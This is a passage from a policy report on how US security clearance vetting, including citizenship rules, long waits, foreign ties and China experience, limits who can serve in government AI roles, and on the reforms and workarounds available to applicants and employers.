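Ordinary vetting gives adjudicators little basis for such a refusal. SEAD 4's allegiance guideline covers matters such as espionage, terrorism and support for overthrowing the government by force, and it rarely comes up in contested cases. ClearanceJobsBlog describes a contractor who got a clearance despite concerns about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and the Three Percenters, an anti-government militia movement. Legal campaigning for stricter AI rules is much milder. But a researcher arrested while blockading an AI company's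 office would have to report the arrest on the SF-86.

Political ties have more clearly affected hiring. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead its AI testing center, now CAISSI, then replaced him. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites* says the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The department said only that it was moving in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Nothing public suggests that Burns had a problem with his clearance.

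The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) examined White House staff hired under Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser to Biden. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some people called those ties a conflict of interest. The article may make future employers more cautious about similar candidates, but it is not evidence that anyone failed vetting.

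At least one AI expert lost a clearance in the August 2025 revocations. Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at NSA, lost both his clearance and his job, as did several other serving officials with reputations for nonpartisan work, Barnes and Haberman reported in the New York Times. NSA's acting director asked Gabbard to spare Nguyen, but she refused, according to WMAL's *NSA Boss Tried to Save Scientist From Clearance Purge* (2025). No public evidence connects the decision to his work on AI.

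The SentinelOne suspension is the most worrying precedent for people at AI companies because employees lost access over a dispute that involved only one executive. The government has not done this to an AI developer's staff. In September 2026, a divided appeals court upheld DoD's decision to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain on national-security grounds, but that case was about the company's products, not its employees' clearances. If a president suspended a whole AI company's clearances, engineers testing models on classified networks would have to stop work immediately, whatever their own records or opinions.

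## How do clearances shape who serves in government AI roles?

Vetting keeps AI researchers out of government in four ways. Some are ineligible because they are not US citizens. Agencies deny clearances to some applicants. Others accept a job offer but withdraw while waiting for a clearance, and many more may never apply. Official statistics cover only the denials, so nobody knows how many researchers the government loses in the other three ways.

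### Four ways to lose a candidate

The citizenship rule excludes people regardless of their record. Helen Toner, an Australian, had just helped found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology when Wiblin and Harris (2019) recorded *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. She said that she would need US citizenship for the kinds of clearance relevant to her work, and that she hoped to naturalize. She expected her nine months in Beijing to be a bigger hurdle than being Australian.

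Non-citizens become eligible for clearances once they naturalize, but ClearanceJobs' *Can a non citizen work in a national security job* (2020) warns that new citizens from countries unfriendly to the United States may then face long delays.

Clearance refusals are rare across the government, though much more common at some intelligence agencies. Applicants who drop out usually take another job, and the agency closes the file without a decision.

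People who never apply are the hardest to count, and they stay away for different reasons. A researcher who intends to keep using marijuana is right not to apply, and the government loses nothing because it could not have cleared that person. Another may wrongly believe that a student loan or a Chinese co-author rules them out. Someone else may expect to pass but not want to wait eight months for a job and then ask permission for every holiday abroad. In these last two cases, the government loses a candidate it could have used.

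### What studies of applicants found

The most direct evidence on applicants dropping out and potential applicants staying away comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its researchers held focus groups in February and March 2022 with students and professionals interested in national-security careers. They also surveyed just over 120 people and published the results in August 2023.

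When a survey asked respondents to choose between a government job and a private-sector job on a similar subject at twice the salary, they split evenly. Money was only part of the reason for choosing the private sector. Some respondents considered the delay between a government job offer and the first day of work, which they thought a clearance could extend to years. Others liked the faster decisions and clearer accountability of private companies.

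The focus groups described how the wait for a clearance can hurt people with little money. One student accepted a summer internship and rented housing in Washington, but the clearance was late, so the student could not start and still had to pay the rent. Some graduates took private-sector jobs because they had loans to repay and could not go so long without a salary. A student loan that would not concern an adjudicator can still keep the borrower out of government by making the wait unaffordable.

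The clearance process also puts off people with families abroad. A federal employee with foreign relatives and a childhood spent partly overseas told CNAS that they had almost gone into the private sector because of the process. They had expected their background to be an asset, but instead asked themselves which relationships they would sacrifice for the job.

These accounts show how people drop out, but not how often. Everyone in the study was already interested in government work, so the sample probably left out many people who had ruled it out. The sample was also small, at about 120 people, and the researchers did not set out to study AI policy. According to CNAS, an initial Top Secret investigation took an average of 400 days in 2019 and 170 in 2021, so some participants may have been reacting to longer waits than today's.

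RAND's 2026 study of applicants' experience took the government's perspective. Walsh and colleagues held four interviews with vetting experts at two agencies and attended three online sessions where contractors' security officers described the problems applicants face. They also reviewed 22 websites and drew on earlier RAND research. The interagency office that runs vetting reform paid for the work. The researchers interviewed no applicants for this study, and they warn that so few interviews may not represent the views of vetting staff in general.

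The researchers' main finding was that the government designed vetting to manage risk and sometimes neglected its effect on recruitment, so confusing rules and poor communication can discourage qualified people. The clearest evidence comes from their review of 16 federal agencies' websites, which they searched as a first-time applicant might, looking for seven basic topics such as eligibility, interim clearances and the steps of the process. They found all seven on only one site and none on three. On nine sites, they found no mention of the whole-person concept, under which favorable facts about an applicant can offset unfavorable ones.

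That omission could deter people who would pass. Security officers told Walsh and colleagues that some applicants believe student debt or foreign travel disqualifies them automatically. Those people applied anyway, but others with the same belief presumably never did, so security officers would not have met them.

Walsh and colleagues report that *National Security Employment* (Stebbins, Girven and Ryan, 2023) found that infrequent contact during a long hiring process made candidates anxious and led some to drop out. Younger applicants were especially likely to feel ignored. In another RAND study, some dual and naturalized citizens said that interviewers seemed to question their loyalty and that they felt the government did not see them as "American enough".

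It is hard to tell whether vetting discourages some groups more than others. *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* (Beaghley, Paige and colleagues, 2023) suggests that officials explore letting applicants volunteer details such as race and gender for independent analysis, separately from their investigation. This data could show who drops out, but it would miss people who never applied.

### A model of 100 researchers

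The refusal rate is a poor measure of the barrier, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 researchers in the United States have the skills a government AI office needs. The percentages below are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic clear, not estimates.

| Stage | Share who get through | People left | People lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are US citizens | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Apply | 70% | 42 | 18 |
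| Stay through the wait | 80% | 33.6 | 8.4 |
| Receive a clearance | 95% | 31.9 | 1.7 |

About 32 of the 100 end up with a clearance. If the government cleared everyone who stayed through the wait, the total would rise only to about 34. If it kept the 95% approval rate but persuaded 85% of the citizens to apply instead of 70%, the total would rise to about 39.

In this example, agencies refuse only one in 20 of the people whose cases they decide, but almost half of the 60 citizens never get a clearance. The barrier can therefore be strong even when the refusal rate is low. A low rate could even be a sign of a strong barrier, if people who expect a refusal don't apply.

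The same point limits how much the government could gain from more applications, because the people now staying away may be harder to clear than those who apply. If agencies cleared only half of the additional applicants who stayed through the wait, the total would rise to about 36 instead of 39.

Refusals also matter much more for some groups than for others. Suppose 100 researchers have close family in China, the other percentages stay the same, and agencies clear half of those who stay in the process. About 17 would get a clearance and another 17 would be refused, almost as many as the 18 who never applied. The stages also affect one another, because a researcher who hears that a colleague was refused a clearance over her parents in Chengdu may decide not to apply.

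Some researchers in the "never apply" row would rather stay in a university or an AI company even if clearances were quick. The model shows where losses can occur, but measuring the effect of vetting would require finding out why those 18 people did not apply.

### Why employers prefer people who are already cleared

A researcher who could pass vetting may still lose the job to someone who already has a clearance. NIST made this preference explicit when it advertised for a cyber expert who was already cleared. Elsewhere, a hiring manager with two good candidates may choose the one who can read classified files sooner.

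Veterans benefit most clearly. CNAS points out that they may have an active clearance, relevant experience and contacts in the department they are applying to. Federal hiring rules also give eligible veterans up to ten extra points when agencies rank applicants by score. Veterans with this preference made up 27% of the federal workforce in fiscal year 2018. That figure does not show how much clearances help, because the same people often have both the points and a clearance.

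Favoring candidates with active clearances can also affect who serves in ways unrelated to security. Far fewer women than men serve in the military, and CNAS cites 2018 RAND research that found veterans' preference in hiring had a statistically significant effect on women's representation among DoD's civilian staff. That research concerned the preference for veterans, but a preference for active clearances would presumably favor many of the same candidates.

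Employers have good reasons for the preference beyond speed. Ten years of handling secrets without trouble is better evidence of reliability than any questionnaire. Former officials also know how an agency makes decisions. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that her center noticed "a real difference in approach and background context" between people who had worked in government and people who had not. She also said outsiders often propose what a whole department should do without understanding how anything gets done there.

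An AI office needs technical knowledge of AI as well as experience of government. A former Air Force officer may know how DoD buys software but not why a language model can pass a safety test and still behave badly in use. A researcher from an AI company may have the opposite gap. An office that hires only from the cleared pool will tend to have plenty of government experience but too little technical knowledge of AI.

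A first clearance is easiest to get early in life, through military service or a student internship. People who miss that chance can find it harder later, when they have a mortgage, a foreign spouse or a specialty that took ten years to learn. Many AI governance researchers came to the subject from philosophy, computer science or law, and had no reason at 21 to think they would need a clearance.

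### Toner's view of the China problem

The clearest account of how vetting might affect China expertise comes from Toner's 2019 interview. Robert Wiblin asked how someone could know China well and still get a clearance. Toner replied that many of the people working on China in the US government had spent little or no time there, and that they did not travel there for work either, because planning a trip caused "a massive headache with clearances".

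She thought a person could get around the problem by living in China to learn about it, then letting any close contacts with Chinese citizens lapse and explaining this on the application. As she understood it, one of the biggest concerns was whether an applicant had close and ongoing contacts of this kind.

Someone who has lived in Beijing without making lasting friends can read Chinese policy documents but has nobody to ask what officials meant by them. Applicants who drop their friends there before applying may satisfy an adjudicator but also make themselves less useful. If the contacts are relatives, dropping them may not satisfy the adjudicator either, since judges have given little weight to reduced contact with family.

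Wiblin suggested that the government was making a bad trade-off, because few Americans would spy for China just because they had made friends there. Toner did not fully agree, saying that foreign governments had a long history of recruiting Americans and that people could spy for reasons other than ideology. She guessed that the United States was "not hitting that trade-off at the optimal spot", but stressed that this was hard to judge without seeing the classified evidence.

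Her caution matters because she had never worked in the US government and had lived in Washington for only about six months. Her description of officials' lack of time in China was informed but second-hand, and she did not say how many officials had lived there. The published decisions on contested cases support her emphasis on continuing contacts rather than time spent in China.

### Mixed signals for people who study China

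The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours warns in its current guide, *China-related AI safety and governance*, that time in China could make a US clearance harder to get. It also reports hearing that a background in China, or possibly even a visit, could exclude someone from some Western government jobs, but it does not say who told it this or which jobs they meant.

The guide says someone who worked in China for a foreign news organization is likely to have less trouble getting a clearance than someone who worked for a body affiliated with the Chinese government. It also warns that several Chinese AI companies, including Huawei, SenseTime and Z.ai, are under US trade restrictions, and that a job at one of them could make a later clearance harder to get. It advises anyone considering a move to China to first talk to people inside the organizations where they hope to work later.

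The warning from 80,000 Hours is sensible, but it adds little evidence to Toner's account because 80,000 Hours cites her as a source for it. The organization also describes the guide as the product of a shallow investigation.

However, the guide also points to the Boren Awards, a US government program that pays for Americans to study languages and cultures abroad. The program is for "aspiring federal government employees" and lists China among its preferred countries for study. It therefore encourages future officials to gain experience that another part of the government may treat as a risk.

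Former participants in Boren, Fulbright and similar programs told CNAS they felt that the hiring process penalized them for the experience that made them good candidates. Friendships they had made in countries such as China, Russia, Egypt and South Korea counted as warning signs. One person learned a language the government needed, completed two government-sponsored fellowships abroad, and then spent more than two years in the hiring process. CNAS estimates that the government spends about $25.6 million on Boren, Fulbright and Critical Language awards.

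That applicant eventually got in, which suggests that a government-funded year abroad is more likely to slow a case than to end it. DoD's lawyers did not list Chinese degrees as a concern in the contested cases described earlier. But a two-year delay can have the same result as a refusal if the applicant takes another job in the meantime.

The government can, without contradiction, want more people who speak Chinese and check whom they met while learning it. A Boren scholar has a good explanation for having gone to China, but official funding for the trip does not remove the risk that a friend made there now reports to an intelligence service. The government wastes the training it paid for when it takes so long over the checks that it loses the scholar.

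### Diplomats barred from working on China

The State Department provides the best-documented case of vetting rules keeping people away from subjects they knew well. For years it placed "assignment restrictions" on some diplomats' clearances. Restricted diplomats kept their clearances but could not serve in a particular country or work on matters related to it. A diplomat with a restriction on China, for example, would have been unable to work on Chinese AI policy.

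About 1,800 State Department employees had assignment restrictions, according to department data in a 2021 bill described in POLITICO's *State Department ends ‘assignment restrictions’ policy that some called discriminatory* (2023). China accounted for the most, with 196, followed by Russia with 184, Taiwan with 84 and Israel with 70. Because China's share was only about 11%, the policy was never mainly about China, although it mattered a good deal to the department's China specialists.

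Thomas Wong grew up in a Chinese-speaking household, studied in China, graduated from West Point and served with the Army in the Balkans. The Japan Times reported in January 2024 that when he became a diplomat more than a decade earlier, security officers barred him from working in China because he might be vulnerable to foreign influence. He contested the decision for years and took up a post at the embassy in Beijing in 2023.

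The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, complained in The Foreign Service Journal (2014) that the State Department had hired some people specifically for a language and then barred them from using it on overseas assignments. In the same article, the association accepted that such restrictions could usefully reduce risk with proper supervision.

The security argument was that diplomats are easier to target in a country where they have relatives, money or former citizenship. US diplomats and intelligence experts also say China still aggressively uses "honeypots", or sexual entrapment, according to The Korea Times (2025). On this view, a restriction was milder than refusing the clearance, because the diplomat could still work on Brazil or Kenya.

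Critics objected that the restrictions fell unevenly. After the department had lifted more than 60% of them, Asian American employees were still three times as likely as white colleagues to have one, according to Matthew Asada's *A Decade-Long Campaign to Reform Assignment Restriction Programs* (2024). Asada was not a neutral observer, because he had led the campaign against the restrictions and, for a time, the association of Asian American staff. The department gave the underlying data only to Congress.

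The threefold gap does not by itself prove bias. Asian American diplomats are probably more likely than white colleagues to have close relatives in China or Taiwan, and a rule based on relatives would produce some gap even if officials applied it fairly. To separate bias from the effect of family ties, the department would have to compare employees with similar ties. However, Asada reports that a 2020 survey of Asian American staff revealed errors and bias in particular cases.

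### Does the ban on new restrictions still hold?

Secretary of State Antony Blinken ended new assignment restrictions in March 2023. He left some existing ones in place but gave employees a way to appeal. The number in force fell from more than 2,000 in 2020 to 636 in 2023. In 2024 the State Department added the ban on new restrictions to its Foreign Affairs Manual. Reports through early December 2026 give no sign that it has reversed the policy.

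The ban on assignment restrictions rests on the State Department's own rules, so a future secretary could probably bring the restrictions back by rewriting the manual. The relevant chapter of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the department to tell employees about decisions that have been pending for more than 30 days, and requires an appeal panel to meet within 120 days of an appeal, but it does not forbid new restrictions. In August 2026 the department abolished its diversity policies for the Foreign Service, according to the Washington Examiner's *State Department abolishes ‘ideologically extreme and discriminatory’ DEI policies in Foreign Service* (2026). Nothing public connects that decision to assignment restrictions.

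The department also kept two related controls. It can bar employees from serving in a country that may regard them as its own citizens, since they might not have full diplomatic immunity there. It also reviews anyone due to serve at a post with a critical threat from foreign spies. Asada cites official figures showing that three of 700 employees (0.4%) failed this review in 2010, compared with nine of 391 (2.3%) in 2022. With so few cases, a handful of decisions could account for much of the increase. Asada adds that Asian American staff reported more delays in these reviews as the department wound down new restrictions. The reviews may therefore have kept part of the old barrier in place.

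### Other reasons for the shortage of China experts

Clearances are only one possible cause of the government's lack of China expertise. The number of Americans studying in China fell sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic, which reduced the number of people who know the country first-hand. But Toner described officials' limited experience of China in July 2019, before the pandemic, so this fall cannot explain what she described. It is more likely to affect the government in the coming years, when the smaller group of students is old enough for policy jobs.

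Pay is a stronger rival explanation, especially for people who know both China and AI. CNAS asked about a private-sector job at double the salary, and some AI companies can offer much more. Pay and vetting also reinforce each other. A researcher who could earn $300,000 a year elsewhere gives up about $200,000 during an eight-month wait without work, far more than a junior analyst would lose.

The government has also dismissed experts it already had. In July 2025 the State Department fired its leading specialists on the South China Sea and closed their office, according to the NPR report *State Dept. cuts China experts as administration says countering Beijing top priority* (Michigan Public, 2025). They were civil servants with years of experience in the region, and many had recently received outstanding performance reviews. The department said other offices would take over essential work.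 One of the dismissed officers said nobody had prepared to hand over the office's duties.

These specialists were among about 1,350 employees who received layoff notices on July 11, 2025. In a May 2026 letter to the department, Bera (2026) wrote that the reasons for the cuts were still unclear. The Senior Foreign Service has also shrunk, from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026). That decline covers every region, and there is no figure for how many of those who left worked on China or technology.

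Vetting did not cause these losses, since people in such posts had normally passed it long before. The State Department may have lost more working knowledge of the region in one month than it lost to clearance refusals in several years, though no figures exist to test that. Vetting does make the losses harder to reverse, because a professor recruited to replace a dismissed specialist would have to go through the whole process. The dismissed specialists could return without a new investigation until about July 2027, if the usual two-year limit applies.

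No published study appears to measure how much AI policy expertise the government loses through vetting. CNAS and RAND studied national-security jobs in general, and neither estimated how many people vetting drives away. The specialist field is small. 80,000 Hours guessed that, as of 2021, fewer than 100 people worldwide were working full-time to improve coordination between China and the West on AI, and many of them were presumably not American. Losing five suitable candidates from such a group could matter a great deal to an agency but would be almost impossible to detect in government-wide statistics.

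In 2021, Congress told the State Department to report how far assignment restrictions left diplomats' language skills unused, based on affected employees' test scores. These figures are the closest thing to an official measure, but the department has not made them public.

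## What can researchers, employers and the government do about the barrier?

A researcher cannot start a clearance case alone, but can do much of the work for the SF-86 in advance. Applicants typically complete the form in a few days, and few people can accurately remember ten years of addresses and seven years of foreign trips in that time.

### What an applicant can prepare

The Alexander Hamilton Society advises students to write down the exact dates of each trip, where they lived (especially for 90 days or more), and how and when they met each foreign contact. It also suggests identifying three or more unrelated people who together have known the applicant for at least the past seven years. Someone who can describe the applicant's conduct abroad is particularly useful, because US investigators may be unable to interview a former supervisor in another country.

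A private record of contacts can include more than the form asks for, since the applicant can work out later which contacts meet the form's definition. But a list of Chinese contacts and their links to the government could endanger those people if an officer found it on a laptop at the Chinese border, so researchers should leave it in the United States.

Good records prevent omissions and save the investigator time, but they don't reduce the concern about a father in Shanghai. Applicants can, however, change their drug use and debt. Someone who hopes to apply in two years can stop using marijuana now and show two years of abstinence by then. The same person can file missing tax returns and start a payment plan long before an adjudicator asks about them. SEAD 4 does not list a lack of credit history as a concern, although the society calls it a "red flag", so a student need not borrow money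 just to build one for a clearance application.

An applicant can remind a reference of when they met, but deleting messages, hiding a friendship or asking a reference to leave something out is concealment. An applicant who has prepared well should be able to give a complete account, including the embarrassing parts.

Guides for applicants are not legal advice. Walsh and colleagues warn that vetting policies change and that people can misinterpret the details. Someone who gave a false answer on an earlier form, or has not filed tax returns for several years, should talk to a clearance lawyer before signing a new form.

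### China first, later or never?

People who want both fieldwork in China and a cleared job have to decide which comes first.

Going to China first is easier to arrange, because a student needs no agency's permission to travel, but the later investigation is slower and includes more questions about anyone the applicant still knows there. The Alexander Hamilton Society warns that six months of study in China may raise questions and suggests keeping a daily diary. A continuing tie, such as a spouse with parents in Chengdu, will be part of every future application. A completed degree matters less with time, and after seven years the applicant no longer has to list the trip in the form's travel section.

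Researchers who wait until they hold a clearance to do fieldwork in China need their agency's permission, which it can refuse. They could leave government to do the fieldwork, but after more than two years away they would normally have to apply for clearance again and explain their new Chinese contacts. As former officials who know secrets, they would also be more attractive to Chinese intelligence than graduate students. Kevin Mallory, for example, had already left the CIA when a recruiter approached him.

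A researcher who never goes to China has the simplest clearance file but misses knowledge that is hard to get from documents, such as how officials talk about a policy in private. Studying Chinese in Taiwan would replace some of the language training, but not the contacts in Beijing. It would still raise some questions, because investigators may struggle to interview people in Taiwan too.

An early stay with a fixed end date is probably the best choice for a student set on cleared work. It leaves the most time between the trip and the clearance form, and lets the student learn whether they want to specialize in China at all. No published figures compare the results of the three choices. Anyone who already has a conditional job offer should ask the agency's security office before booking a trip.

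### Influence without a clearance

Many researchers can affect AI policy without ever seeing a secret, but each route has limits.

| Route | What a researcher can do | What the researcher gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Think tank | Publish proposals and advise officials | The power to decide, and the chance to check proposals against intelligence |
| Congressional office | Draft laws and question agencies | Classified briefings and a role in individual export decisions |
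| Analysis of open Chinese sources | Produce findings that anyone can use and check | Evidence of what Chinese officials say in private |
| Unclassified federal post | Test models, write standards or run programs | Any part of the work that becomes classified |
| State government | Write and enforce state AI laws | Defense, intelligence and export control |

People who work outside the executive branch mainly give up control over how a policy works in practice. 80,000 Hours argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than a lack of good ideas. For example, a think-tank researcher may persuade BIS to tighten a chip rule, but BIS staff then decide which license applications fall under it. If they misunderstand the technology, the researcher may not find out until the chips have shipped.

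Working in Congress offers more direct power. According to 80,000 Hours, committee staff tend to be more involved in writing legislation than staff in members' personal offices, though committee jobs are harder to get. Nearly all congressional jobs are partisan, so an aide's influence can shrink after an election. Working for one party may also rule out a later political appointment under the other.

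Unlike their cleared colleagues, analysts who use open Chinese sources, such as laws, company filings and procurement notices, can publish what they find, so Congress, allied governments and AI companies can act on it. But official documents may describe what Beijing wants people to believe, and Chinese authorities can take a useful source offline. An analyst with access to intelligence is more likely to notice when a published plan differs from the real one.

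80,000 Hours also recommends considering state governments, which move faster and attract fewer applicants than federal offices. However, Congress could override a state law that a researcher has spent two years writing.

These routes can also lead to cleared work later. If a think-tank researcher becomes known for good work on chip exports, an agency has a reason to sponsor their clearance and wait for it. That is harder in a junior job where nobody outside the office sees their work.

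### How employers can work around the wait

Horizon runs two fellowships that deal with the wait differently. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms of the regular program, and Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026) gives those of the faster one.

| | Horizon Fellowship, 2027 | AI Rapid Response Fellowship, 2026 |
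|---|---|---|
| Intended for | People starting a policy career | People with relevant experience, including former officials |
| Placements | Federal agencies, Congress and think tanks | Executive-branch offices |
| Application deadline | August 30, 2026 | July 22, 2026 |
| Start of placement | Usually summer 2027 | As soon as possible |
| Base salary | $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows, $190,000 or more for senior fellows | $170,000 to $200,000 or more for fellows, from $250,000 for senior fellows |

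Horizon prefers applicants to its faster program who hold or have held a clearance, because several possible hosts require one and people who have held one before can start sooner. It still invites others to apply and expects some placements to need no clearance. All fellows in this program must be US citizens.

The regular program has more time for vetting but uses little of it, because fellows have no agency to sponsor a clearance until Horizon matches them with a host. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November 2026, train fellows part-time from January to March, and match them with hosts in April and May.

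Suppose an agency chooses a fellow on May 31, 2027, opens a Top Secret case that day, and has the fellow start on July 1. If the case takes 243 days, the latest average for contractors, the clearance arrives at the end of January 2028. That leaves five months for classified work in a 12-month placement, or 17 if Horizon renews the fellowship for a second year. If the agency had opened the case at the end of November 2026, the clearance would have arrived about a month after the fellow started. Matching fellows with hosts earlier would make the placement much more useful to an intelligence or defense office, but fellows would have to choose a host before finishing their training.

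Horizon places junior fellows only in think tanks, for six months. That is shorter than the average wait for a Top Secret clearance, so most of them would have finished the fellowship before receiving one. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles, according to Binghamton University. The program selects people who want such jobs, so the figure does not show how many would have found one without the fellowship.

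Other fellowships mostly avoid the problem. The Federation of American Scientists says participants in its Impact Fellowship usually get a background screening and no clearance. Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Common questions* says that every fellow in that federal technology program must pass a public trust check, and that interviewers tell candidates if a placement requires a higher level. Early notice lets someone with close family in China choose a different placement before giving up another job.

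Agencies can also divide the work between cleared and uncleared staff. Suppose an office wants to test whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. An uncleared AI expert can write the testing software and try it on harmless chemistry questions. A colleague with a Q clearance can then add the classified questions, run the test and mark the answers. The expert starts work months earlier than if they had to wait for a clearance, but may never learn about a flaw that shows up only in the classified results.

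Borrowing a cleared person from another office is faster still, particularly within DoD, which takes about two days to accept someone it has already vetted. The borrowed official may know little about AI, but an uncleared specialist can supply that knowledge if the official understands enough to ask useful questions without revealing classified information.

For new hires, a preliminary determination can shorten the wait to weeks if the job includes enough unclassified work. Employers can avoid some delays by checking for missing fingerprints and requesting the right level of investigation. Walsh and colleagues recommend standard checklists and training for recruiters and security officers, along with regular updates for applicants. A monthly email might keep an applicant from assuming the agency had forgotten them and taking another job, though it would not speed up the case.

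### Is the government's main reform working?

The government launched its vetting reform, Trusted Workforce 2.0, in 2018. It includes the new questionnaire, continuous vetting, automated decisions on simple cases and a reduction from five investigation tiers to three. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government work because of the vetting experience.

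The clearest success is a smaller backlog of background investigations. Overbaugh (2026), then DCSA's acting director, told a House committee in February 2026 that pending investigations had fallen from 725,000 in April 2018 to about 100,000 (*An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*). The number has since risen, and a contractor's employee still waits about eight months for a first Top Secret clearance.

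GAO (2025) found that by January 2025, almost seven years after the reform's launch, agencies had only partly carried out most of its initiatives. Overbaugh told Congress that earlier testimony from DCSA's leaders had been "too rosy" and that weak oversight had allowed the agency to fail. He promised the full system by the end of 2028, but the computer system behind it is already years late, so applicants should not plan their careers around that date.

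Some of the changes could help sooner. DCSA is expanding interim Secret clearances by using automated rules to approve eligible people while the full investigation continues. This could help an engineer with a simple background start a Secret-level job at DoD. It would do little for a candidate for BIS or NSA, where AI posts generally require Top Secret with SCI, or for anyone whose foreign ties need closer review.

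The Performance Accountability Council also reports that in early 2026 an online platform began showing applicants the status of their cases. Knowing where a case stands may persuade some people to keep waiting. It will be hard to tell whether the platform works, because DCSA does not plan to start surveying applicants about their experience until December 2027, and the survey will miss people who never applied.

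Better public information could, at little cost, reach researchers who don't apply because they wrongly expect to be denied a clearance. Walsh and colleagues suggest a central library of official guidance in plain language, with the same information on every agency's website. A researcher who read there that student debt and a Canadian co-author are not disqualifying might apply.

None of these changes affects the citizenship rule or the standard for judging family ties abroad. They can shorten the wait for an applicant with parents in Chengdu, but they don't improve their chance of approval.

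### AI in background checks

DCSA is also using AI to speed up background checks. In June 2026 DiMolfetta quoted an agency official saying the aim was for AI "to make these little tiny decisions" and then bring the results to a human. The agency described the improvement as going from "months to hours".

Contractors' Top Secret cases still averaged 243 days in September, so that saving must apply to only part of the process, or to few cases so far. AI could be most useful for routine work, such as comparing job dates on a form with employment records. It is less suited to judging whether a researcher's friendship with a Chinese academic creates a risk, because that depends on facts that may not be in any database.

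If software marks every unfamiliar foreign university as a possible problem, applicants who studied abroad will wait longer, even though a human makes the final decision. If it misses a false answer, the human may never look for it. DCSA does not appear to have published error rates for either mistake.

### A faster line for AI specialists

Several official proposals go further and focus on technical or AI staff. In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress created in 2018, called for the intelligence agencies to reform clearances at Top Secret and above and to accept one another's clearance decisions. This would shorten the wait for a clearance and make it easier to change agencies. The commission also proposed a civilian reserve of technologists who would work for the government for at least 38 days a year, which would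 help people who are willing to serve but not to leave their jobs.

In October 2024, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* directed national-security agencies to use all available powers, including faster clearance procedures where appropriate, to fill shortages of AI staff. There is no published figure for how many AI specialists the memorandum helped agencies clear, or how quickly.

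President Trump returned to the idea of a reserve in June 2026 with the AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a concept Small Wars Journal calls "novel and untested". The government could clear the reserve's members before a crisis only if it treated membership as a position that justified a clearance.

Horizon also points to US Tech Force, OPM's program of temporary federal jobs for about 1,000 technologists, which is due to recruit for AI security roles. Temporary jobs make it easier to try government work, but a long vetting delay is a bigger problem when the job is temporary.

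In the defense act for fiscal year 2020, Congress set a goal for agencies to decide 90% of Secret cases within 30 days and 90% of Top Secret cases within 90 days by the end of 2021. Nearly five years after that deadline, contractors' Secret cases take 197 days on average. Recent defense bills do not appear to have created a separate fast track for AI specialists.

A fast track might not delay other applicants much. DCSA carried out 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal year 2025, according to Overbaugh. If the agency moved 500 AI specialists to the front of the line, they would make up about one case in 286. Deciding who qualifies would be harder, since many employers would have a reason to describe their candidates as AI specialists. A fast track would also help simple cases most, because investigators cannot make foreign witnesses answer sooner.

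### Would faster vetting help spies?

A foreign intelligence service could benefit if investigators had less time to find contradictions, or if agencies gave more people access before finishing their checks. The danger is greater for AI staff who would see both government secrets and companies' unreleased models. Without a published measure of investigation quality, outsiders cannot tell whether speed has already caused investigators to miss problems.

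Supporters of reform answer that vetting can be faster without being less strict. An adjudicator who opens a file after two days instead of two months can ask the same questions. Walsh and colleagues add that a clearer, fairer process may make applicants more willing to share information, which would help investigators. This is plausible, but their study did not test it.

The answer is weaker for interim clearances, where supporters rely on continuous vetting to catch problems later. The Performance Accountability Council says continuous vetting alerts reveal information that no one had reported. But the number of alerts awaiting an investigator tripled in one quarter of 2026, and an automated check of credit and criminal records would probably miss a friendship like the one that led to Glenn Duffie Shriver's recruitment.

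Contractors have seen limited security benefits from Trusted Workforce 2.0 so far. The National Association of Federal Veterinarians' *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far* describes a GAO survey in which 45% of contractors said the reform had made no difference to their ability to manage risks when taking on new staff. Another 24% said they had no basis to judge, and 35% had difficulty getting information after an alert about an employee.

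Putting more vetting records in shared computer systems also creates a security risk. In 2015, two breaches at OPM exposed sensitive information, including vetting files, on more than 22 million people, as Czyz reminded Congress. Such files can show a foreign intelligence service who has debts, relatives abroad or an embarrassing past. A faster system therefore needs strong data protection.

The government could let DCSA grant conditional approval under Guideline B to people with family abroad, as it already can for people with debt. An AI specialist with parents in China might get access to files on domestic cyber defense but not on Chinese intelligence, and be interviewed every few months about foreign contacts. This would keep some expertise that the government now loses. But Chinese officials could still threaten the parents, and the interviews would not stop them. Conditional approval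 would be easiest to justify for jobs that involve few secrets and where the agency can easily limit what the person sees.
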